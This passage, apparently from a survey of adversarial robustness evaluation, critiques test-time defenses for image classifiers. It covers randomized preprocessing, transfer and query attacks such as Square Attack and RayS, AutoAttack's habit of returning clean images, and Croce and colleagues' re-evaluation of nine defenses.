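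The defense adds uniform random noise of up to 8/255 to every pixel value, then takes 20 sign steps of 4/255. Wu and colleagues reported that it raised the robust accuracy of a network by Gowal and colleagues from 63.22% to 65.70%. They counted an image as robust only if it survived all nine of their attacks, which they had computed on the static model.

They also tried attacking the defended system, in effect using BPDA with the identity. On a network by Carmon and colleagues, this lowered accuracy only from 66.38% to 65.78%, still above the static model's 63.17%. The attack used a single random start per step instead of averaging over several.

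Croce and colleagues reimplemented the defense, since its official code was not available, and built a stronger attack. They used APGD with the targeted DLR loss and five target classes, running 50 steps for each. At every step they averaged over four random starts and used the identity as the backward pass. They computed the perturbations on a five-step copy of the defense and tested them on the full 20-step version. They did this for three adversarially trained networks, by Gowal and colleagues, Carmon and colleagues, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion.

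| Static model | Static accuracy | Defended, attack from the static model | Defended, attack from the five-step copy | Defended, worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | 63.0% | 65.9% | 61.1% | 61.0% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 59.2% | 65.5% | 59.6% | 59.2% |
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion | 45.0% | 54.1% | 45.8% | 45.2% |

The defense appears to gain three to nine points when perturbations are computed on the static model, but essentially all of that gain disappears under the adaptive attack. On the first network, the defended model does two points worse than the static one, though that is a difference of only 20 images out of 1,000.

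It is unclear how much of this came from averaging. Croce and colleagues also changed the loss, the step-size rule and the number of targets, and four samples are few by the arithmetic above. The random start may matter little after several large sign steps. An attack with a fairly small compute budget of 1,000 gradients per image was enough.

### Fixing the random seed

An evaluator can also remove the randomness by running the defense with the same seed every time. An ordinary attack then needs no averaging. Comparing its result with that of an EOT attack on the random version helps separate the effect of the randomness from that of the defense's optimisation.

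Croce and colleagues averaged over the randomness of a purifier by Mao and colleagues, which takes 40 gradient steps on an objective computed from random transformations of the image. Accuracy was 58.4% with 16 samples per step and 56.4% with the seed fixed, so the randomness made little difference. The purifier did not help in either form, since the static model had 59.4% accuracy.

A large gap is harder to interpret. The EOT attack may have been too noisy, or the randomness may protect the model because one perturbation has to fool many draws instead of a single known one. Repeating the EOT attack with more samples helps distinguish the two, since accuracy should keep falling if noise was the problem. A low fixed-seed accuracy doesn't refute a claim about the random defense, as with Liu and colleagues' known-draws test of diffusion purifiers. High fixed-seed accuracy doesn't establish robustness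 either, because sign steps and vanishing gradients can mask the gradient even without randomness.

The test can easily mislead, as it did with DiffPure. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) measured 67% robust accuracy with one fixed seed, 83% when the defense alternated between two, and 88% with full randomness. They concluded that most of the robustness came from the denoising. But later attacks brought the fully random version down to about 47%, below the fixed-seed figure, so all three numbers mainly reflect a weak attack. The jump from one seed to two already suggested this, because although fooling two draws is harder than fooling one, an attacker can average over two known draws without sampling noise. They also describe the initial noise as DiffPure's only random component, but its denoising steps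 add noise too, and it is unclear whether the fixed seed covered that noise.

Fixing the seed also makes brute-force checks possible. Lucas and colleagues search a grid of points in a slice of one to six dimensions around an image and compare the result with PGD in the same slice. On k-Winners-Take-All, a deterministic defense known to mask gradients, the grid found 95% of the images that any method could break, while PGD found 63% with one start and 91% with 20. On an undefended model, PGD with 10 or more starts found all the breakable images. The slices are tiny compared with the full image space, so finding no adversarial examples in them is weak evidence of robustness, but finding ones that PGD misses is good evidence of masking.

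### How much robustness random preprocessing adds

Gao and colleagues argue that random preprocessing protects a model only to the extent that it disrupts the model's predictions. Training the classifier on the defense's random outputs restores its clean accuracy but also makes it less sensitive to the randomness, so the protection shrinks.

They illustrate this with single-number inputs drawn from normal distributions with standard deviation 1, centred on −1 for one class and +1 for the other. The attacker can shift an input by 1. The defense adds noise with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Gao and colleagues measure robustness as the share of initially correct inputs that stay correct. The last column below gives robust accuracy over all inputs, which follows from the same formulas.

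| Version | Clean accuracy | Still correct, of those correct before | Still correct, of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Noise, original classifier | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| Noise, retrained classifier | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| Noise, retrained, many votes | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

In this example, the defense never improved robust accuracy as it is usually defined. Its apparent gain came from dividing by a lower clean accuracy.

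The experiments on real images follow the same pattern. After Gao and colleagues fine-tuned the classifier on transformed images, attacks succeeded on nearly all Imagenette images with up to six BaRT transformations. These success rates cover only images that the model classified correctly before the attack, so they are not directly comparable with the robust accuracies elsewhere.

Their account of voting is less general. In the one-dimensional example, a vote over many noisy copies gives exactly the same predictions as the undefended classifier, because noise around a single threshold doesn't change the majority decision. But an image classifier has a curved boundary in thousands of dimensions. Voting can smooth that boundary, and seems to do so for DiffPure. The noise doesn't have to be unpredictable for this to happen, so a fixed set of noisy copies can also smooth the boundary. This fits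 Lucas and colleagues' result for randomized smoothing on CIFAR-10, where fixed and fresh noise gave about the same accuracy under PGD once the vote included around five copies.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that defenses rarely gain from randomness unless there is a principled reason to use it. Sitawarin and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 are consistent with some benefit, since random transformations raised accuracy under their best attack from 0% to 29.91%. Adding adversarial training raised it to 41.30%, but two adversarially trained networks without randomness reached 45.30% and 46.89%.

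## Transferred attacks and attacks that use only predictions

An attacker can also ignore the defended model's gradients. A transfer attack computes the perturbation on another model, usually the static model, and applies it to the defended system. A query attack runs the defended system on many versions of an image and uses the returned class scores, or just the predicted labels, to decide what to try next. Success with either attack is conclusive, because the final image fools the real defended system within the perturbation budget, but failure may only mean that the attack was too weak.

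### Choosing a surrogate

In a transferred attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a model called the surrogate. The static model is the obvious choice because the defended system contains it, but perturbations computed on it can miss weak points that the defense introduces. For example, AID-Purifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 12 points higher under a transferred attack than under a direct one. The static model may also mask its own gradients, as in the defense by Qian and colleagues. It is therefore best to use several surrogates, including a simplified copy of the defense if possible.

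An attack that works well on the surrogate, the model used to compute it, can still transfer badly to other models. *Delving into the pixels of adversarial samples* (2021) shows a perturbation from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The perturbation fools one ImageNet network but not two others. The perturbed image lies just past the surrogate's decision boundary, and another model's boundary is in a different place. For transfer, the attacker should use the whole perturbation budget and maximize the surrogate's loss.

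### The AutoAttack pitfall

AutoAttack is a natural source of perturbations to transfer, but its output is unsuitable because it can include clean images, so the defended model would be tested partly on those. AutoAttack runs its four attacks in turn, each on the images that are still classified correctly, and stores a perturbed image only when an attack succeeds. It returns the original image if all four attacks fail or if the static model misclassified that image from the start. This is harmless when AutoAttack measures the static model's robustness, which only requires counting successes.

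Suppose the static model misclassifies a share $m$ of the clean images, AutoAttack fools it on a further share $s$, and it resists on the remaining share $r$. If the defense leaves correct predictions on clean images alone, its measured accuracy is

$$r + s\,q + m\,u,$$

where $q$ is the share of the successful perturbations that the defended model classifies correctly, and $u$ is the share of the static model's clean mistakes that it corrects. Neither can be negative, so the defense can't score below the static model's robust accuracy $r$. Almost any change to the model's decisions will look like a gain.

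SODEF, a defense introduced by Kang, Ding and colleagues (2021) in *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*, shows how large the effect can be. It takes the features $z(0)$ that a network extracts from an image and evolves them under a learned differential equation, $dz/dt = F(z)$, up to a time $T$. A fixed linear layer then classifies $z(T)$. Training encourages $F$ to have stable resting points near the features of each class, so that slightly perturbed features flow back to the same point. Kang and colleagues reported that adding SODEF to an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network raised its accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 from 53.69% to 57.76%.

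Croce and colleagues transferred perturbations from the static model in two ways:

| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | $\ell_2$, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Static model | 53.9% | 59.1% |
| SODEF, images returned by AutoAttack | 60.9% | 66.8% |
| SODEF, APGD images with the highest loss | 52.2% | 58.2% |

SODEF appears to gain seven points or more over the static model on AutoAttack's output, but it does slightly worse than that model on perturbations that maximise the loss. In the $\ell_\infty$ case, the static model misclassifies about 14.5% of the clean images and AutoAttack fools it on about another 31.6%, so AutoAttack returns more than two thirds of the images unperturbed. SODEF could reach 60.9% by classifying about a fifth of the perturbed images correctly. Its 52.2% accuracy on the loss-maximising perturbations is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy, and Lee and Kim's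 direct attack later reduced accuracy to 49.28%.

The same mistake adds about three points to measured robust accuracy in two other cases. Hedge Defense on the network by Gowal and colleagues scores 69.2% against AutoAttack's output and 65.9% against highest-loss perturbations. The purifier by Mao and colleagues scores 67.0% and 63.9%. AutoAttack returns fewer clean images when the static model has almost no robustness, as with undefended CLIP, because it then succeeds on nearly every image the model initially classifies correctly.

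A sound transfer test goes as follows:

1. Run APGD on the surrogate for every test image, including those that the surrogate already misclassifies.
2. Let each run use all its iterations, and keep the image with the highest loss whether or not it fools the surrogate.
3. Repeat with other losses, target classes and surrogates.
4. Run the defended system on every version, and count an image as robust only if all of them are classified correctly.

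The second step requires changing the default settings in standard code. The APGD implementation in Torchattacks, a PyTorch library of attacks, records both the highest-loss image and the latest successful one, but the option that selects the highest-loss image, `best_loss`, is off by default. A quick check is to compute the largest pixel change in each returned image, which should be close to $\epsilon$ for almost every image. A change of zero means that the attack returned the original image.

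### Square Attack: searching with scores

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, search for a perturbation by trial and error. Their attack needs only the class scores, from which it computes the margin between the correct class and its strongest rival. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget it starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each shifted by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random in every colour channel. Each iteration then works as follows:

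1. Pick a square at a random position.
2. In each colour channel, choose a sign at random and set the perturbation of all pixels in the square to $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ accordingly.
3. Run the model. If the margin has shrunk, keep the change, and otherwise undo it.

The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. If the first ones cover 80% of a CIFAR-10 image, their sides start at 29 pixels and are down to about two after 10,000 iterations. The attack stops as soon as the model misclassifies the image.

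The attack keeps nearly every pixel's change at the limit of the budget, so it compares points that are far apart, and the flatness of the loss between them doesn't matter. In the earlier two-bowl example, a single full-budget shift would have crossed the border despite the tiny derivative.

Kang and colleagues' own results for SODEF contain a warning of this kind:

| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Static model | With SODEF |
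|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 56.08% | 70.90% |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 53.70% | 64.15% |
| FAB | 54.18% | 82.92% |
| Square Attack | 59.12% | 62.21% |
| All four combined | 53.69% | 57.76% |

Square Attack is the weakest of the four attacks on the static model but the strongest on SODEF. It has less information than the others, so if it does best, the gradients are probably misleading. Combining the four attacks on SODEF also lowers accuracy by more than four points compared with the best single attack, so each attack missed images that another one broke. On the static model, combining them barely lowers accuracy further.

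Kang and colleagues found similar evidence in a transfer test. They used PGD with a larger budget of 0.1 and tested SODEF on a different CIFAR-10 network. SODEF kept 55.59% accuracy when they attacked it directly, but only 34% against perturbations computed on a ResNet18 with no differential equation. They name gradient masking as a possible reason.

A failed Square Attack doesn't rule out gradient masking, though. On CIFAR-100, at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, it left an ordinary network without SODEF at 84.52% accuracy, while the full AutoAttack left 0.00%. Kang and colleagues report that SODEF raises accuracy under AutoAttack to 79.10% when the features evolve up to $T=10$. That accuracy was only 4.33% at $T=6$ but 78.80% at $T=8$, with clean accuracy at 88.00% for both. Features that evolve for longer contract further, which also shrinks the gradient, so the sudden jump looks more like vanishing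 gradients than robustness. Square Attack can't distinguish between the two here, because it already failed on the network without SODEF.

*A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) points out that AutoAttack's version for randomised defenses contains only gradient attacks, which can fail under gradient masking. An evaluator has to add Square Attack separately and average the margin over several runs at each comparison. Without averaging, Square Attack will keep some changes only because the defense's randomness made them look effective.

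### RayS: searching with labels

Some defenses distort the scores as well as the gradients. Chen and Gu (2020), in *RayS*, use only the predicted label. Their attack looks for the direction in which the decision boundary is closest to the image:

$$\min_{d \in \{-1,1\}^n} g(d), \qquad g(d) = \min\{\,r > 0 : \text{the label of } x + r d \text{ is not } y\,\}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of pixel values, and every value moves up or down by the same amount $r$. The attack succeeds if it finds a direction $d$ with $g(d) \le \epsilon$.

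RayS starts with all signs positive. It then flips the signs of one block of pixel values at a time, first the whole image, then each half, each quarter and so on. After each flip it asks a single question, namely whether the model still errs at the best distance found so far. If not, the new direction is no better and RayS drops it after one query. If so, a binary search finds the new, shorter distance to the boundary. (The printed pseudocode swaps the two branches of this search, so a literal reimplementation would fail.)

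Chen and Gu compared attacks on five static models, each trained with some form of adversarial training. They used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), and up to 40,000 queries per image. SignOPT is an older attack that also uses only labels.

| Training method | PGD, 100 steps | Square Attack | RayS | SignOPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 50.6% | 52.7% | 54.0% | 85.1% |
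| TRADES | 56.3% | 56.1% | 57.3% | 84.0% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.1% | 58.2% | 42.5% | 88.2% |
| Feature scattering | 70.4% | 55.3% | 44.5% | 87.1% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 75.3% | 69.0% | 46.9% | 84.2% |

On the first two models, whose gradients are informative, RayS is slightly weaker than PGD. On the other three, it lowers accuracy by 18 to 28 points more than PGD does. Square Attack produces only part of this drop. Chen and Gu's explanation is that the distance to the decision boundary measures how close an image is to being misclassified, while a loss is a poor guide to it.

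SignOPT, which was designed for $\ell_2$ budgets, barely lowers the accuracy of any of the five models. An evaluator who ran only SignOPT would have concluded that all five were very robust.

### The anti-adversary defense

Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, propose a purifier that makes the classifier more confident in whatever it already predicts. It records the static model's label $\hat y$ for the incoming image $x'$, then takes two sign steps of 0.15 each that lower the loss for that label:

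$$\gamma_{k+1} = \gamma_k - 0.15\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\gamma_k} L(f(x' + \gamma_k),\, \hat y)\big), \qquad \gamma_0 = 0 .$$

The classifier then receives $x' + \gamma_2$. The two steps can move a pixel by up to 0.30 of its range, almost ten times the attacker's limit of 8/255. Alfarra and colleagues reported that accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 60.53% to 79.21% on a network trained with the AWP method.

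But if the steps raise the confidence in $\hat y$, then $\hat y$ remains the top class, whether or not it is correct. The defended model therefore has the same decision boundary, adversarial images and true robust accuracy as the static one. The actual steps could occasionally overshoot and change a label, but clean accuracy changed by at most 0.04 points on the five CIFAR-10 networks in the AutoAttack comparison.

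The defense changes the loss. For example, suppose there are two classes, let $u$ be the log-odds of the correct class, and suppose the purifier moves $u$ ten units further from zero without changing its sign.

| Static log-odds | Prediction | Static loss | Defended log-odds | Defended loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Right | 0.31 | 11.0 | 0.00002 |
| 0.1 | Right | 0.64 | 10.1 | 0.00004 |
| −0.1 | Wrong | 0.74 | −10.1 | 10.1 |

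As the attacker approaches the boundary, the static loss doubles, but the defended loss stays close to zero and then jumps. In this example the tiny slope still points the right way, so sign steps would still work. On a real network the gradient's direction is also less reliable, because the classifier computes it at an image far from the one under attack, and the purifier's sign steps have no useful derivative. The scores are unreliable too, because they reflect how much confidence two large steps can add, which may not match how close the original image is to the boundary. This probably explains why Square Attack also failed, leaving the defended AWP network at 80.7% accuracy and the static one at 66.2%.

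The static and defended models predict the same labels, so an attack that uses only labels proceeds identically on both. Croce and colleagues ran RayS with 10,000 queries and measured 66.6% accuracy for each model. Perturbations transferred from the static model left both at 63.7%. Neither attack was especially strong. Any adversarial image that fools one model also fools the other, so the static model's 60.53% accuracy under AutoAttack is a tighter upper bound on the defended model's robust accuracy too.

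Alfarra and colleagues note that every perturbation that fools the static model also fools the defended one, and infer that the static model's robust accuracy is a lower bound on the defended model's worst-case robust accuracy. Their observation implies that it is an upper bound, which rules out 79.21% as the worst case.

They also argue that attackers who see only a model's outputs are more realistic, and that robustness against them is valuable in itself. The layer holds up well against attacks that estimate gradients from scores. One such attack, using 5,000 queries, reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 5.8% without the layer and 77.0% with it. But such an attacker can switch to RayS, which the layer doesn't hinder. In Chen and Gu's tests, RayS fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 network on 99.8% of images, using about 800 queries on average.

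Alfarra and colleagues tried two label-only attacks on 100 images. Boundary Attack left both models at 86.0% accuracy. The other attack left the static model at 85.0% and the defended one at 86.0%, a difference of one image, which they call a notable improvement. The static model's robust accuracy was already known to be about 60%, so both attacks missed adversarial examples for about 25 in every 100 images.

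### Comparing the defended model with the static one

Croce and colleagues recommend that a defense should improve on its static model under transfer, Square Attack and RayS, as well as under white-box attacks. SODEF fails on transfer, even though perturbations computed on the static model should favour the defense. The anti-adversary layer improves on its static model by 14.5 points under Square Attack but shows no gain under transfer or RayS, so one good result is not enough. Passing all three tests doesn't prove robustness either. AID-Purifier beat its static model under transfer on CIFAR-10 but did worse than the static model under direct attack.

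How much evidence a failed query attack provides for a defense depends on how well the same attack does on the static model, where white-box attacks usually provide a reliable reference. If Square Attack or RayS comes within a few points of that reference, its failure on the defended model is some evidence of robustness, but the failure of an attack that falls 25 points short, as Boundary Attack did, is almost none. Even a good result on the static model may not carry over to a randomised defense, which can give a different label on each query and disrupt the binary search in RayS. DiffPure, which is randomised, looked far stronger under Square Attack than it later proved to be under gradient attacks.

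## The 2022 re-evaluation of nine defenses

Many of the attacks described so far come from one study, in which Croce and colleagues tested nine test-time defenses from 2020 and 2021. They compared each defended system with the static model inside it. In the five cases where the static model was already robust, the defense did not make it more robust.

### The nine results

Seven of the defenses purify the input and two adapt the model. Six had appeared at leading conferences, one at a workshop and two as preprints. Croce and colleagues chose recent defenses that covered all the common components. They left out older defenses that others had already analysed and some that appeared too late, and they list 14 of these in an appendix. One of the 14 is DiffPure, which did no better than the nine when Lee and Kim attacked it. The nine are not a random sample, but there is no sign that they were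 unusually weak.

The comparison used CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 (2/255 for closed-loop control). Most tests used 1,000 images, and the attacker had full white-box access. Earlier sections covered the attacks on eight defenses. The ninth, from *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision* (Mao, Chiquier and colleagues, 2021), is a purifier that compares each image with others in its batch.

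| Defense | Claimed | Re-measured | Static model | Change from static |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | −1.7 |
| Hedge Defense | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | −2.0 |
| Anti-adversary layer | 79.21% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 0.0 |
| AID-Purifier | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | −5.5 |
| Purifier by Mao and colleagues | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | −1.0 |
| Closed-loop control (2/255) | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% | +5.6 |
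| Purifier by Shi and colleagues | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | +3.7 |
| Purifier by Qian and colleagues | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | +4.9 |
| Purifier by Yoon and colleagues | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | +33.7 |

Each of the first five defenses used a static model that was already robust. None made its model more robust, and four scored below it. For Hedge Defense and the purifier by Mao and colleagues, the gap was only one or two percentage points, or 10 or 20 of the 1,000 images, so the results show only that these two defenses did not help.

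The evidence that AID-Purifier and SODEF reduced robustness is stronger. AID-Purifier also lowered robust accuracy by about five points on CIFAR-100. Croce and colleagues tested SODEF on a second, larger network, which had 66.56% robust accuracy without it. The SODEF paper reported 71.28% with the defense added, but this fell to 64.20% when they counted only images classified correctly under both transferred perturbations and AutoAttack.

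The last four defenses lost more than half of their claimed accuracy. Three kept a gain of four to six points over a static model with little or no robustness. Gains this small may only mean that the attack missed a few images.

The 33.7% for the purifier by Yoon and colleagues is harder to dismiss, although all five robust static models in the table do better. Their results suggest that much of the protection came from the noise they add before purifying. Accuracy under their BPDA attack rose from 6.08% at a noise level of 0.05 to 70.01% at 0.25, the level they chose. More noise smooths the classifier's decisions, but it also makes the attacker's gradients noisier, so the higher accuracy could reflect real protection, a weaker attack, or both.

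At the 0.05 noise level, accuracy was 66.94% under perturbations computed on the static model, about 61 points higher than under the BPDA attack. An evaluation that used only the static-model attack, which ignores the defense, would have missed nearly all of the weakness.

### Limits of the study

All the re-measured figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy. For the anti-adversary layer, Croce and colleagues reduced accuracy to 63.7% with transferred perturbations, below the 66.6% in their summary table.

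Croce and colleagues had to rewrite Hedge Defense and retrain the network for closed-loop control, so the versions they tested were not exactly the originals. Their copy of closed-loop control scored 34.5% under the original attack, below the published 50%, but their summary table lists 34.5% as the reported figure.

The study covers small, pixel-level changes to images. It does not prove that test-time defenses must fail, and Croce and colleagues still call them "a promising avenue of research", partly because extra work by the defender might force even more work on the attacker.

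### A purifier that depends on the batch

Mao and colleagues noticed that perturbations that fool a classifier also disturb a contrastive objective, which needs no labels. The objective uses several randomly cropped and recoloured views of the incoming image. A small network on top of the classifier should place these views close together and far from views of other images, the negatives. For two views $i$ and $j$ of the same image, with features $z_i$ and $z_j$, the loss is

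$$-\log \frac{\exp(\cos(z_i, z_j)/T)}{\sum_k \exp(\cos(z_i, z_k)/T)},$$

where the sum also runs over the negatives and the temperature $T$ is 0.2. The purifier adds noise to the image and then takes 40 gradient steps to lower this loss. It may move each pixel by up to 16/255, twice the attacker's budget.

On an adversarially trained network by Carmon and colleagues, they reported that accuracy with the defense rose from 60.22% to 67.79% under AutoAttack and from 60.90% to 63.83% under a 200-step margin-loss attack. They had computed all the perturbations on the static model. AutoAttack was the strongest of their five attacks on the static model but the weakest on the defended one, as one would expect if many of the images it returned were clean.

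They did consider an attacker who knows the defense. They could have alternated between running the purifier and updating the perturbation, but they expected this to produce unstable, obfuscated gradients. Instead, they searched for misclassified images that already had a low contrastive loss. The more weight they put on the contrastive loss, the weaker the attack became, so they concluded that attackers do best to ignore the defense.

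Like the similar attack by Shi and colleagues, this one never runs the purifier, so its failure is only weak evidence about whether attacks that do run it would fail. Mao and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, their method raises an upper bound on accuracy, but accuracy can stay the same when that bound rises.

In the published code, the negatives are the other images in the batch, which are also under attack. Croce and colleagues therefore let the attacker change every image. To fit the test on one GPU, they cut the batch from 512 images to 50. The smaller batch apparently did not weaken the defense, which still had 63.9% accuracy against perturbations transferred from the static model, almost exactly the published figure. BPDA with EOT then lowered accuracy to 58.4%, one point below the static model's, and fixing the random seed lowered it by another two points.

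### How many images the attacker controls

In a batch-based defense, the purified version of each image depends on all the others. Write $X'$ for a batch of $B$ attacked images $x_i + \delta_i$, and $D_i(X')$ for the purified version of image $i$. An attacker who controls the whole batch solves

$$\max_{\delta_1, \dots, \delta_B} \; \sum_{i=1}^{B} L\big(f(D_i(X')),\, y_i\big),$$

with every $\delta_i$ inside the budget. An attacker who submits only one image chooses a single $\delta_i$ and may not know what else is in the batch. Robustness against the second attacker is a weaker claim, and a paper should state which one it means.

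The difference probably had little effect on the 58.4% figure. If the attack used the identity as its backward pass, as is usual, its gradient left out the effect of each image on the purification of the others, so each perturbation targeted only its own image even though the attacker controlled all 50.

Croce and colleagues also wrote a version with separate negatives that the attacker could neither see nor change. Perturbations transferred from the static model were enough to remove any gain this version had over that model. In the original setup, the same kind of transfer left an apparent gain of 4.5 points. The purifier may therefore have benefited from comparing each image with other attacked images, which a deployed system would rarely do because it receives mostly clean ones. This remains a guess because Croce and colleagues give no exact figure for their version.

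Shared batches also create a risk that robust accuracy doesn't measure. Test-time adaptation updates a model on incoming data to cope with changed conditions, so one user's images can affect another's predictions. In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023), attackers who controlled 5% of a batch could make the model give chosen wrong labels to over 92% of the images they targeted, without modifying those images. The targeted images came from ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted photographs. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) studies a model that attackers and ordinary users query online, and measures the attack by the error rate on the ordinary users' images.

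### Defenses that learn from the test images

Transductive defenses train or adjust a model on the unlabelled test images before classifying them. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021) studied them in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*. In their basic setting, the attacker submits a perturbed batch $U'$, the defender uses it to produce a new model $\Gamma(U')$, and that model classifies $U'$. Every change to the batch therefore also changes the model under attack.

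A simple attack fools the current model, lets the defense adapt to the result, and then attacks the adapted model. It can go round in circles, because images that fool one model may not fool the next. Greedy Model Space Attack (GMSA) keeps all the models $F_0, \dots, F_i$ obtained so far and attacks them together:

$$U^{(i)} = \arg\max_{U'} \frac{1}{i+1} \sum_{j=0}^{i} L(F_j, U'), \qquad F_{i+1} = \Gamma(U^{(i)}).$$

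At the end, the attacker keeps the batch that was most effective against the model adapted to it. A variant maximises the lowest loss instead of the average. Averaging the loss over several models resembles EOT, which averages it over random draws.

Chen, Wu and colleagues tested four such defenses, including two of their own, on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. For each test image, runtime masking and cleansing (RMC) retrains the network on the 1,024 most similar images from a training set that includes adversarial examples. Defensive entropy minimization (DENT) adjusts the scale and shift parameters of the normalisation layers to make predictions more confident. Of the researchers' own defenses, one uses domain-adversarial training (DANN), a method for adapting models to new kinds of data, and the other repeats adversarial training from scratch for each batch.

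| Defense | Static model | Defended, AutoAttack on the static model | Defended, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMC, ordinary network | 0.0% | 94.2% | 8.0% |
| RMC, adversarially trained network | 44.3% | 77.9% | 39.6% |
| DENT, network by Carmon and colleagues | 57.3% | 61.7% | 58.4% |
| DANN | 0.0% | 66.6% | 5.5% |
| Fresh adversarial training | 45.3% | 72.1% | 54.1% |

They used AutoAttack's standard code, so where the static model is robust, the third column probably includes many clean images.

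GMSA was essential only against DANN, which kept 53.98% accuracy under the simple attack. Against RMC, the simple attack was about as effective as GMSA. Against DENT, plain PGD on the static model was also about as effective, provided that it searched for confident mistakes, which DENT tends to reinforce. The DENT paper had reported gains in robust accuracy of more than 20 points, measured by running AutoAttack directly on the defended model. Under the strongest attack, DENT changed robust accuracy by between −0.6 and +2.4 points across seven networks.

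DENT did even worse when the attacker could choose the order of the images. Chen, Wu and colleagues collected up to 256 attacked images, sorted them by label and submitted them in batches. All seven defended networks were less accurate than their static versions, by 2.5 to 7.7 points. DENT's objective rewards predictions spread evenly over the classes, so when a batch contains only a few classes, it probably pushes some correct predictions towards wrong ones. The researchers did not report clean accuracy for sorted batches, so some of these errors might occur without perturbation.

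Fresh adversarial training gives the only clear gain, nine points, but this may come entirely from the secrecy of the new weights and not from the use of test images. As described, the defender trains a new model with new random choices after the attacker has submitted the batch. The attacker can only prepare perturbations on ten similar models and hope that they transfer, whereas the static model faced a direct attack. To keep the weights secret, the defender would have to repeat 110 epochs of training for every batch.

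*Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) presents a later defense that combines transduction with the option to reject an image instead of classifying it. The paper reports 73.9% on CIFAR-10 under attacks that include GMSA, compared with 66.6% for the best ordinary model. But its scoring counts rejecting a perturbed image as a success and rejecting a clean one as an error, so the two percentages measure different things.

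### The recommendations and what came of them

Croce and colleagues end with advice for evaluating test-time defenses:

1. Transfer perturbations from the static model and from other models, keeping the highest-loss images even when they fail on the surrogate.
2. Check with Square Attack and RayS that the defended system is more robust than the static model.
3. Attack the whole defense with gradients where possible, using APGD with several losses and restarts.
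4. Where gradients fail, try several approximate backward passes.
5. Average over any randomness, or fix the seed.
6. Design an attack for the particular defense, and expect it to be stronger than one that ignores the defense.

An attack is faulty if it becomes weaker when the attacker knows the defense, because the attacker could always have ignored the defense. Mao and colleagues found that knowing the defense weakened the attack in this way.

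Kulkarni and Weng (2024) followed this advice closely in *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*. Their defense predicts a label from a slightly noisy copy of the image, then runs the classifier again with one layer reduced to the neurons that matter most for that label. They tested it with three attacks run on the defended model and six transferred from the static model, and counted an image as robust only if all nine failed. On CIFAR-10, the defense improved robust accuracy by 0.9 to 1.8 points under this test, compared with 1.5 to 4.1 under AutoAttack alone.

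They also retested Hedge Defense, SODEF and the anti-adversary layer on three networks. The defenses' results differed from the static model's by −0.40 to +0.50 points, which independently supports the 2022 result.

Their own gain is less certain than the results from the nine attacks suggest. When they removed the noise on one network, the gain under all nine attacks vanished, although AutoAttack still measured a gain of 2.4 to 2.8 points. The transferred attacks thus showed that AutoAttack had overestimated the noiseless version's robustness. With the noise restored, the gain was 1.3 to 1.8 points, smaller than that overestimate. The noise may also have made the transferred attacks less reliable.

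Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023) took the 2022 results as a reason to avoid adapting to each input. In *Robust Feature Inference*, they project the classifier's last-layer weights once onto the feature directions they estimate to be most robust. This produces a static model that standard attacks can test directly.

Other papers have followed the advice to varying degrees. *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) runs both PGD with EOT and AutoAttack on its whole defense and reports the lower accuracy. Su and Balogh designed attacks on their CLIP defense that use its augmentations, threshold and step size. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) generates its main attacks on a separate model, without differentiating through the deployed one. The paper states that its claim covers only such attackers and leaves fully adaptive attackers as an open problem.

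*SmoothShift* (2026), which presents a defense for models that process images and text, includes an attack that uses BPDA and EOT. It also reports that perturbations made for one setting of the defense usually work less well against another, which it suggests may help in practice. This helps only if the attacker doesn't know the setting, and a white-box attacker knows it unless the defense picks it at random for each image.

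## The computing cost of defenses and attacks

A robust accuracy figure depends on how much computation the attack used, and a test-time defense increases the computation needed for every attack step. If a defense takes 50 times as long to run as its static model, an evaluator with a fixed amount of GPU time can take only about a fiftieth as many attack steps. The weaker attack makes the defense look better than it is. The defender also has to do the extra computation on every image, and could have used it to run a larger static model instead.

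### What the defenses cost to run

Croce and colleagues timed their nine defenses against the static models inside them:

| Defense | Work on each image | Running time relative to static model |
|---|---|---|
| SODEF | Solves a differential equation for the features | 2× |
| Purifier by Qian and colleagues | One gradient step | 4× |
| Anti-adversary layer | Two gradient steps | 8× |
| AID-Purifier | Ten gradient steps | 40× |
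| Hedge Defense | 20 gradient steps | 46× |
| Closed-loop control | Five forward and four backward passes | 59× |
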